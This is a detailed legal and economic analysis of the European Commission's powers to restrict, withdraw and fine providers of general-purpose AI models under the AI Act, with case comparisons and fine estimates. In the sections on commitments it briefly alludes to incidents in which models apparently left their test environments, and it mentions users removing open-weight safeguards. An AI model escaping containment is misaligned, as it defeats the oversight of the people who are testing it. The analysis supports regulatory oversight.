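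The better reading is that point (c) covers breaches of Article 55. Otherwise the Commission could directly order a developer to publish a training summary, but could do nothing about poor protection against theft without first evaluating the model. A developer might argue instead that point (c) is only a last resort for companies that have ignored measures under points (a) or (b). The order of the list somewhat supports this, but the article contains no such condition, and Recital 164 describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the obligations on model providers in general.

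The gap matters less than it seems, because the Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without first ordering it to do anything. But a fine punishes the developer for what it has already done, and the Commission may mainly want the developer to secure the servers this week.

### Interim measures

Investigations take months, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in that time. Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute, therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It sets these conditions, as published by the European Commission:

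- The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
- The Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.
- The Commission must act before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The Commission has a similar power under competition law, but with stricter conditions. The damage must be irreparable as well as serious, and the order must apply for a specified period, according to slides from the College of Europe. The Commission has rarely used this power. Its interim measures against the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019 were the first since 2001.

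The condition on timing is odd, since the need for urgent action may only become clear during an investigation. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) called it an arbitrary constraint and asked the Commission to remove it. It also asked for an explicit statement that interim measures can cover models already on the market. The final text made neither change. Leaving out the statement about existing models should not matter much, because "making available" in the Act includes continuing to supply a model as well as launching it. The timing condition could matter soon, however. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, it can no longer order interim measures in those cases under Article 5(3), though it can still use Article 93.

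#### Whether the Commission could create this power

The AI Act does not mention interim measures. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation, a weaker kind of law than the Act. Van der Mei explains in *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post-Lisbon* that under the EU treaties, implementing acts, unlike delegated acts, cannot supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law.

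A developer would first argue that the two provisions the Commission cites as its legal basis do not cover an order to keep a model off the market. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires the same for proceedings that may end in a fine. The order is neither an evaluation nor a fine, and the Commission has to issue it before any such proceedings begin. The developer could add that the EU's legislators included interim measures in the Digital Services Act, so they chose to leave them out of the AI Act.

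The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. Competition rules then let the Commission end breaches but did not mention interim measures. The Court held that the power to end breaches implicitly included the power to order interim measures, according to Dechert's *EU Seeks to Impose Interim Measures in Broadcom Antitrust Probe*. Legislators wrote the power to order them into competition law only later. By the same reasoning, the power to withdraw a model could include the power to suspend it during an investigation.

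The comparison with *Camera Care* is imperfect because the Commission has less need of an implied power under the AI Act. Without one in *Camera Care*, it would have had to wait for its final decision, by which time the damage might have been done. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can restrict a model without waiting for a finding that would justify a fine, and it can postpone the hearing if the matter is urgent.

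A court could avoid striking down Article 5(3) by treating it as a procedure for using Article 93 quickly. An order to stop supplying a model in the EU would then probably survive, because Article 93 already allows it, but an order to halt a training run probably would not, because Article 93 does not clearly allow that. The Commission would be wise to cite both provisions in any interim order. Citing Article 93 would also make the order easier to enforce, because Article 101 lists fines for ignoring measures under Article 93 and does not mention interim measures.

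### What an order does to different models

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI *systems* (European Commission, *Article 3*). Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. The same distinction makes sense for models, but the effect of either measure depends on how the developer distributes the model.

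When a model is behind an API, the developer runs it on its own or rented servers, so it can stop serving European customers within hours, using their billing details and internet addresses to identify them. Anthropic showed how quickly this can happen when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to comply with the American export controls. Withdrawal and recall are almost the same here, because customers have no copy of the model. Some people will get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to rely on one. The Commission can also order a narrower restriction, such as limiting the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers.

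An order binds the model's developer, but much of the disruption falls on European companies that use the model in their products. Suppose a German company sells software that uses an American model to summarise medical records. If the developer shuts off the API, the software stops working, although the German company has done nothing wrong. The company may be able to connect another model in a few days, but it would then have to repeat its own testing, which could take months for a medical product. If the developer has installed the model on a customer's machines, it may be unable to disable the model and would have to ask the customer to delete it. If the risk allows, the Commission could reduce the damage by stopping new sales immediately and giving existing customers time to switch.

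Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, anyone who has the weights can copy them, run them offline and pass them on, and the developer usually does not know who they are. The developer cannot block or update these copies remotely, as it could with a phone app. Many open licences are also irrevocable, so the developer cannot later withdraw users' rights. It can remove the weights from its own pages, close its API, warn the business users it knows about and stop releasing updates. But other people will have uploaded copies, compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware, and fine-tuned versions under different names.

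A developer therefore could not carry out an order to recall every copy, and the Commission could hardly fine it for failing to do so. An order to stop distributing the model would still be useful, because it would deter companies that care about their legal position and make the model harder to find for people with little technical skill. It would do little to stop a criminal group that already has the weights.

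Blocking the release of a new model disrupts European users least, because nobody depends on the model yet. If the developer plans to release the weights openly, an order could keep the model out of circulation only before release. Article 5(3) appears to allow such an order, since it refers to preventing a model from being made available. But the developer could argue that an unreleased research model is outside the Act, as in the dispute over the summer's tests. The Commission would also need signs of a breach that had already happened, such as a failure to notify the Commission of the model or to assess the risks of developing it.

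The AI Office would also have little time to act, because developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model and the Office may not see the Model Report until release day. Before then, it would have to spot the problem from the earlier notification, a whistleblower or its conversations with the company. Even a successful order would apply only to the EU market. If the developer published the weights in the United States or China, Europeans could download them the same day.

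### Websites, cloud companies and app stores

When the developer cannot or will not act, the Commission can turn to the companies that distribute its model. It would have to do so under other laws, because Article 93 applies only to providers.

The market surveillance regulation is the most useful law here. If a product poses a serious risk that nothing else will remove, Article 14(4)(k) lets an authority require a website or app to remove content about the product or display a warning. If that fails, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the site or app. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows that the AI Office now has these powers over the AI systems it supervises, which include most chatbots that run on their developer's own model. The AI Office does not have these powers over the models themselves.

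The Digital Services Act may cover some of what is left. Its broad definition of illegal content covers offers of products that break EU law, and those products could include the weights of a non-compliant model. Anyone can notify a hosting company of illegal content, and a company that knows about it and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. But the Digital Services Act does not give national courts and authorities the power to order removal. They need that power from another law, and the AI Act does not provide it for models.

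| Company | What it could do | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Remove the developer's chatbot app in the EU | Market surveillance powers of the AI Office, if the chatbot poses a serious risk |
| Internet provider | Block the chatbot's website | The same, if a demand to remove content or show a warning has failed |
| Site that hosts weights | Delete the developer's files and known copies | A notice under the Digital Services Act; no clear power to order removal |
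| Cloud company selling access to the weights | Stop offering the model to Europeans | No order under Article 93; a national authority could act if the company sells a complete AI system |

The AI Office is therefore better placed to remove a Chinese developer's chatbot from European phones than to remove its weights from a website. Most of the public would notice if the chatbot disappeared, but the weights would matter more to someone planning a cyberattack. Large hosting and cloud companies might well cooperate anyway, because they have European customers and are subject to other EU rules, but a small file-sharing site outside the EU has less reason to.

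### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against two major chatbots. It used privacy law both times, but the cases show what blocking can achieve.

On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and no check on users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had given users more information about how it used their data, let them object to its use in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

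Blocking led a foreign company to make specific changes within a month. But most of these were new notices and forms, which a company can add in weeks. A developer would find it much harder to make its model worse at designing cyberattacks without damaging its ability to write ordinary code.

The block also briefly disrupted programmers' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly, which may explain some of the recovery. Programmers now rely on AI far more than they did in early 2023, so a similar block would probably disrupt more work today unless they could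 easily switch to a rival model.

DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The next day, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. On 30 January, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Without the app, new users had a harder time getting the chatbot, but people could reportedly still reach it through the website.

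In a later case, opened in June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had previously denied being subject to European law, but it was willing to make a small, specific change when a regulator offered to end a case in return.

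### Withdrawal or binding commitments

The AI Act allows a similar bargain for models in the systemic-risk tier. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

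Commitments suit the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic better than withdrawal. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from Europe would not make a test environment in California more secure. OpenAI could instead commit to having outsiders check the isolation of its test environments before it switches off a model's safety filters, and to monitoring the tests while they run. A threat to restrict the model in Europe would still help get the company to agree.

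Withdrawal makes more sense when the danger comes from customers' use of the model, and the developer controls access but refuses to fix the problem. If outsiders showed that anyone could use a model's API to plan attacks on power grids, the Commission should restrict the model first and discuss commitments while the restriction is in force, rather than spend three months negotiating beforehand. But it would also have to consider that if it withdrew an American model with imperfect safeguards, some users would move to open-weight models such as Kimi, whose safeguards they can remove.

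Commitments also have weaknesses. The rules for AI systems expressly allow the AI Office to fine a company that breaks a binding commitment, but Article 101 does not list this as a ground for fining the provider of a model. The Commission could reopen proceedings, request the same measures under Article 93, and fine the provider if it still refused. It could also argue that breaking a binding decision breaches the Act, though a provider would dispute that. The AI Office must publish the commitments it accepts for systems, but neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation requires this for models, so outsiders might never learn what a developer had promised.

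The Commission can solve some of these problems by drafting the commitments carefully. A promise to "strengthen testing procedures" would be almost impossible to enforce, but the Commission could easily check a promise to report, within five days, every case in which a model leaves its test environment. That promise should also cover the developer's future models, because the model that caused the problem may be obsolete within months. The developer could also agree to publish the commitments and pay for an outside assessor who reports to the AI Office.

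The most valuable commitment from a developer of open-weight models would be about its next release. The developer could agree to offer the new model only through its API for the first three months, and to publish the weights only if no serious problem had emerged. European users would still get the model, and the developer could switch it off during that period if something went wrong.

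## Fining a company and collecting the fine

The Commission can fine a developer whether or not it also orders changes to the model. Article 101 of the Act limits a fine to 3 per cent of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Every provider with a turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million limit, because the article sets no lower limit for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times its annual turnover, although the fine must also be proportionate.

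As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101.

### Grounds for a fine

According to the text on the European Commission's website, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

- broke the relevant rules of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
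- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate.

The same ceiling covers all four. Article 101 contains no lower ceiling for withholding information or access, although some commentary gives one. Christoph, for example, puts it at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99, which covers other companies. According to the law firm Houthoff's summary, *AI Act*, the lower limit there applies to misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify products. The Digital Services Act may have added to the confusion, because it sets a separate 1 per cent limit for misleading answers, according to Prighter's copy of its enforcement rules, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

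The difference matters most for a company with something to hide. Suppose its annual turnover is €10 billion and its internal messages show that managers ignored a warning. If the fine for withholding information were limited to 1 per cent of turnover, the company could withhold the messages and risk €100 million instead of handing them over and risking €300 million for the original breach. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for withholding them is also €300 million. The Commission might fine the company for both breaches, although the article does not specify whether the maximum applies to each breach or to the total.

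The Act gives no formula for the actual amount. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the developer has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. A first fine for a late document would probably be far below the maximum.

### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

A *periodic penalty payment* grows each day that a company fails to obey an order. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider in "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but the sentence that gives the Commission its power to impose penalties mentions only fines. The time limits in the implementing regulation on proceedings also refer to periodic penalty payments, but that regulation cannot create a power that the Act does not contain.

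The Digital Services Act expressly allows the Commission to impose recurring penalties. The Commission can charge a very large online platform up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Prighter. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. When legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they added recurring penalties for AI systems but did not change Article 101. A court would therefore probably conclude that the Commission cannot impose them on a model provider.

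This weakens the Commission's position against a company that refuses to cooperate. Once the company has paid a fine for denying access to its model, it can refuse for another month without paying more. To fine it again, the Commission would have to make a new demand, wait for the company to refuse, and repeat the whole procedure. Restricting the model would put more pressure on the company, but the Commission would need enough evidence to justify the restriction.

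### From opening a case to a decision

The European Commission first opens proceedings, then sends the company preliminary findings that describe the suspected breaches. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time.

The reply can be at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 40,000 words, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A company must attach translations of any supporting documents not in an EU language, so three weeks could be very short for a Chinese developer that wants to rely on its internal records. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing.

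After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the developer's outside advisers can normally see its full file. If an adviser takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission. Technical experts on frontier models often move between evaluators and developers, so some may be reluctant to become advisers.

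The Commission then issues a decision either fining the company or closing the case. The regulation sets no deadline for this decision. The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

#### The time limit

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Any step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five years, including a request for information, a request for access to the model or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The Commission must still impose the fine within ten years in total, plus any time during which the EU courts are reviewing its decision.

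If a developer fixes a security weakness on 1 September 2026, the Commission initially has until 1 September 2031 to fine the developer. If the Commission sends a request for information on 1 October 2028, the new limit is 1 October 2033. It can extend the limit again with further requests, but not beyond 1 September 2036 unless the case goes to court. If judges annul a fine after several years because of a procedural mistake, the extension for court proceedings may give the Commission time to correct the mistake and issue a new decision.

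These time limits are generous for an industry that replaces its models every few months. The Commission is much more likely to run short of useful evidence than to miss a deadline.

#### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge the Commission's decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU's judges *unlimited jurisdiction* over the fine, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase it, so a company that challenges its fine risks a larger one.

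The judges may find the breach harder to review than the amount of the fine. EU courts traditionally give the Commission some leeway on complex technical assessments, but they check whether its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusions. In a case about inadequate mitigation, the developer could submit its own engineers' analysis of the Commission's tests. The judges would have much less to disagree about if the case concerned a missing document.

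### What the largest developers could owe

The maximum fine depends on the company's turnover in the "preceding financial year". EU competition law uses similar wording, which the courts normally read as the last full year before the decision. The year in which the Commission decides therefore makes a large difference to the maximum fine for a fast-growing company.

Anthropic is an extreme example. Its filing for a stock market listing shows revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*). The updated filing shows $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (research firm Sacra, *Anthropic*), including about $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

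OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor commentary, cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By August, its annual *run rate* was above $40 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A run rate extends recent sales over a full year, so it overstates the turnover of a company that was smaller at the start of the year. OpenAI's turnover for 2026 will probably fall between four times the first-quarter figure and the run rate.

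| Company | Turnover used | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | More than €300 billion, implied by Christoph's estimate of the fine | More than €9 billion |
| OpenAI, low estimate | $22.8 billion (first quarter of 2026 × 4) | $680 million |
| OpenAI, high estimate | $40 billion (run rate in August 2026) | $1.2 billion |
| Anthropic, decision in 2026 | $4.59 billion (2025) | $138 million |
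| Anthropic, decision in 2027 | About $50 billion (2026, estimated) | $1.5 billion |

Anthropic's maximum fine will therefore rise about elevenfold on 1 January 2027. The Commission could hardly finish a case before then, because it had not opened one by 6 December and must give the company three weeks to reply. As long as Anthropic keeps growing, any delay also increases the maximum.

If a provider belongs to a larger group, the parties may dispute whose turnover determines the maximum fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the data protection case, the Court of Justice calculated the maximum from the turnover of the whole economic unit. But data protection law refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that can cover a whole corporate group, while Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover. If the provider were a small subsidiary of a large technology company, it could argue for a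 much lower maximum. The Commission would answer that companies could then escape large fines by reorganising.

#### Compared with European revenue

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The company does not appear to have published a figure for the EU. Even if the whole third came from the EU, a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue would equal about 9 per cent of a year's EU revenue. If the EU accounts for 15 per cent of worldwide revenue, which seems more realistic, the fine would equal 20 per cent of a year's EU revenue.

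Anthropic could afford the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so the fine would use up about 1 per cent of that. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and an unexpected fine would still be unwelcome.

#### Compared with delaying a release

A developer often has to choose between releasing a model now and spending another month on tests and safeguards. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. Suppose the EU provides 15 per cent of that, or $28 million, and a new model would increase sales by a quarter. Delaying the model for 30 days would then cost:

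- about $210 million if the company delayed it only in the EU;
- about $1.4 billion if it delayed the model everywhere.

The maximum fine of $1.5 billion is about seven times the cost of a European delay, but only slightly more than the cost of a worldwide one. A company would also consider how likely a fine is. If it thought it had a one in ten chance of receiving the maximum, the expected fine would be $150 million, less than the cost of even the European delay. These figures are for revenue, not profit, and they leave out the damage a breach could do to the company's reputation and the customers who would switch to a competitor during the delay and never come back.

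An order to withdraw from the EU could cost more than the fine. At $28 million a day, Anthropic would lose $1.5 billion in revenue in about 55 days. Investors may also worry more about other effects of regulation than about fines. Simeon Hyman, a strategist at the fund manager ProShares, told Almazora that safety incidents could hurt the company by increasing scrutiny and compliance costs and delaying its products, but he did not mention fines.

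Google's maximum fine also depends on its parent Alphabet's income from search and advertising. Alphabet could owe more than €9 billion over a model that earns much less than that in Europe, so it has a strong financial reason to comply even if its AI business there is small.

### Fines for conduct before August 2026

The Act does not settle whether the Commission can now fine a company for breaking a duty between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duties applied but Article 101 did not.

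The argument in favour is that the conduct was already unlawful. The European Commission describes that year as a period in which providers "must comply with their obligations" before its enforcement powers begin. On this reading, the delay postponed enforcement but did not limit which breaches the Commission could act on. Article 101 applies when a provider has "infringed" the rules and gives no starting date, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission fine conduct up to five years old. The EU published the Act, including Article 101, in 2024, so companies could have expected fines.

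But Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU courts have applied this principle to competition fines as well as criminal sentences. No fine applied to model providers before 2 August 2026, so any fine for conduct that ended before then would be heavier. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, writes that the Act "carves out" the penalties for these providers and postpones them. A company that read the Act in 2024 would have expected fines to start in August 2026, which undermines the argument that it had fair warning. The five-year limit also gives the Commission little support, because a time limit only restricts a power to fine that already exists.

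The objection based on the Charter seems stronger, at least for a breach that had ended by 2 August 2026. If a developer should have published its training summary in November 2025 but did so only in March 2026, the Commission would take a considerable legal risk by fining it. If the summary was still missing in October 2026, the breach continued after Article 101 began to apply, and the Commission can fine the developer for at least the period from August.

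The Commission can still act on older conduct. It can ask about events in the spring of 2026, and if the company gives a misleading answer now, that is a new breach that carries the full maximum fine. The Commission can also order changes under Article 93, because an order to fix a continuing problem is not a penalty for past conduct.

### Collecting inside the EU

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes Commission decisions that impose a payment on a company enforceable, so the Commission does not have to sue the company first. A national authority checks only that the decision is genuine and attaches an enforcement order. Collection then follows that country's rules of civil procedure, much as it would for a private debt. The Commission's recovery rules, as reproduced by EU Monitor, also allow it to seek an enforcement order in court.

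Fines by Ireland's Data Protection Commission show why direct enforcement matters. The regulator has fined companies about €4.5 billion but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay, and appeals can take years. The delay comes from this procedure, since the companies have plenty of money in Ireland.

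A Commission fine needs no such confirmation, and a challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend it. Companies that challenge competition fines usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so the money is available if they lose. An appeal against an AI Act fine could still take years, but the developer would have less to gain from delay.

#### What the Commission could seize

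If an American developer refused to pay, the Commission would look for property that the company owns in the EU. This could include:

- bank accounts;
- shares in European subsidiaries;
- fees that the subsidiaries owe their parent;
- payments that European customers owe the developer.

Money in a subsidiary's own bank account is harder to reach, because the subsidiary is a separate company and would owe nothing if the Commission fined only its American parent. In competition cases, the Commission often avoids this problem by holding several companies in a group jointly liable. To do the same under the AI Act, it would first have to show that the subsidiary was itself a *provider*, because Article 101 of the Act allows fines only on providers. Otherwise, it could seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but selling them would be slow.

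Customer payments are also harder to seize than total sales suggest, because some customers pay a partner instead of the developer. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网. When a German bank buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the bank owes an Amazon company, and Amazon owes Anthropic a share. If an American part of Amazon pays Anthropic that share in the United States, a German court may have nothing to seize.

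#### Outside the EU

American courts would probably not help the Commission much, because they generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. Most states have adopted laws that recognise foreign judgments for money but exclude fines. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has such a law. A company that wins a contract dispute in Paris can often collect from an American debtor, but the Commission usually cannot collect a fine this way. Chinese courts seem no more likely to help.

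The Commission has five years to collect a fine after the decision becomes final, and each attempt at collection restarts the period. Unlike the period for imposing fines, this one has no ten-year maximum. If a developer ignored a fine in 2027 and opened its first European office in 2035, the Commission could still collect the fine then, provided it had kept trying.

### Clearview AI and developers with nothing to seize

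Clearview AI is an American company that has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet. Its customers, mostly police forces and government agencies, upload a picture of a person and get back other pictures of that person. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €100 million in total, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Clearview did not challenge those decisions, and it has not paid.

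The authorities tried adding more fines. In May 2023, France fined Clearview again because it had not paid the first €20 million (Fortune, 2024). When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, it threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. Clearview said that it served only intelligence and investigation agencies outside the EU. If that is true, it had no European sales to lose and could ignore additional fines too. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* describes this as a gap in the EU's power over companies with no physical presence there.

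In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations crimes, so the managers could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe. The Commission could not pursue managers this way under Article 101, which provides only for fines on companies.

Clearview has contested a fine in the United Kingdom, where it argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Such an order may worry a company like Clearview more than a fine, although a regulator would also struggle to enforce the order from abroad.

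If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google refused to pay a fine, the Commission could try to collect it from the company's European assets, and customers would have to worry about whether the company would stay in the European market. These companies will probably challenge a large fine in court and pay if they lose.

A developer that only publishes open weights could resemble Clearview much more closely. Moonshot is less isolated because it sells access through an API. If it also rents computing capacity from European data centres, enforcement might reach any deposits or advance payments it has made. But those sums could be small, and the company could move its business elsewhere as soon as it received the preliminary findings. The Commission should look for such a developer's assets before it announces a case.

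## The Commission's enforcement record and pressure from Washington

The Commission has not yet finished a case against a model developer, but it enforces two similar laws against large technology companies. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The Digital Markets Act sets competition rules for the largest platforms, such as Google Search and Apple's App Store. Past cases under these laws are the best guide to how quickly and firmly the Commission will enforce the AI Act and how it responds when the US government objects.

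### How long cases take

| Company, law and subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Decision and fine | Time from opening to decision | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Digital Services Act: misleading blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025, €120 million | 24 months | Challenged in 2026 |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act: limits on app developers advertising cheaper offers elsewhere | March 2024 | June 2024 | April 2025, €500 million | 13 months | Challenged in 2025 |
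| Meta, Digital Markets Act: making users pay or accept tracking | March 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025, €200 million | 13 months | Challenged in 2025 |
| Google, Digital Markets Act: favouring its own services in search, and limits on app developers | March 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026, €890 million in two fines | 28 months | Under consideration in July 2026 |

These cases took 19 months on average. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must aim to reach a decision within 12 months. It nearly met that target for Apple and Meta but missed it by 16 months for Google. The AI Act sets no target for how long a decision should take.

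Developers release models much faster than the Commission decides cases. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after about three months. At that pace, a developer would release four more models during a case as quick as Apple's and nine during one as slow as Google's. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 over models from the first half of that year, and took between 13 and 28 months, it would reach a decision between January 2028 and April 2029.

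Companies learn of the Commission's objections long before the decision, and some change their conduct in the meantime. Google had begun testing changes to its search results before the Commission fined it, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission can also move quickly when it wants one specific change. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. The case ended in August, after 105 days, with TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

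Appeals can add years to enforcement. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Google had recently lost its appeal against a $4.5 billion antitrust fine that the Commission imposed in 2018 over the Android operating system.

The recent fines were also well below the maximum. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025, according to Startmag. The two Google fines together came to about $1 billion, or one-fortieth of that limit. The same fraction of Anthropic's likely maximum fine under the AI Act in 2027 would be less than $40 million, which the company earned in about five hours in the third quarter of 2026. The Android fine shows that the Commission sometimes imposes much larger penalties, but a developer has little reason to expect the maximum for a first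 breach.

### How far the precedents apply to AI models

The Commission enforces all three laws itself, and it has started enforcing the AI Act at a similar speed. It opened the X case less than four months after the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. Under the AI Act, it sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Bloomberg reported that it might open proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027 over the summer's incidents. That would be four or five months after the powers began.

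Christoph argues that the early platform cases influenced companies before the Commission fined anyone, because companies saw it requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. None of the early cases he describes led to a fine in the first year. He also notes that the platform team was larger than the AI Office and had years of experience with competition law.

Evidence is harder to obtain for AI models. Anyone can see whether Google puts its own hotel listings at the top of a page, and the hotel sites that lose business have good reason to complain. Very few people outside OpenAI can see how it isolates a test environment. The Digital Markets Act's rules are also fairly specific, whereas the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is vague.

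The X case is the closest precedent because the Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The €120 million fine concerned the blue ticks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not those systemic risk duties. The investigation into illegal content and manipulation was still open after two years. The AI Office's first fine will probably also concern something concrete, such as a missing document or an incomplete answer. A decision that a developer's safeguards were too weak could take much longer.

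### What Washington threatened and what changed

In February 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. His administration has since threatened the EU repeatedly, often citing Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US government finds unfair.

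| Date | Threat or demand | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A Section 301 investigation after a $3.5 billion antitrust fine on Google | The US Trade Representative said in April 2026 that possible actions were still "in draft" |
| November 2025 | No lower tariffs on steel and aluminium unless the EU loosens its digital rules | The EU refused, and the steel tariff is still 50 per cent |
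| December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | No sign that Washington imposed any |
| June 2026 | A 100 per cent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes | No sign that Washington imposed it |
| July 2026 | A Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff over the €890 million Google fines | No formal notice of an investigation appears to have followed |

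*Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025) reports that Trump made the September 2025 threat the day after the fine. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer made the comment about drafts to a congressional committee, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. Greer said he wanted changes in these countries' policies, not tariffs for their own sake.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would agree to "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). EU competition commissioner Teresa Ribera replied the same day that the EU's digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). Washington reportedly repeated the condition in October 2026. The digital rights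 campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico article in which two people said the Commission had passed it on to EU governments as a warning.

The latest exchange began on 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office gained its powers, when Washington said that the Google fines put the EU-US trade deal at risk (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). Two days earlier, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation into both platform laws. Trump announced an investigation on 24 July. He said that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission does not appear to have reversed them.

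#### Tariffs with other stated reasons

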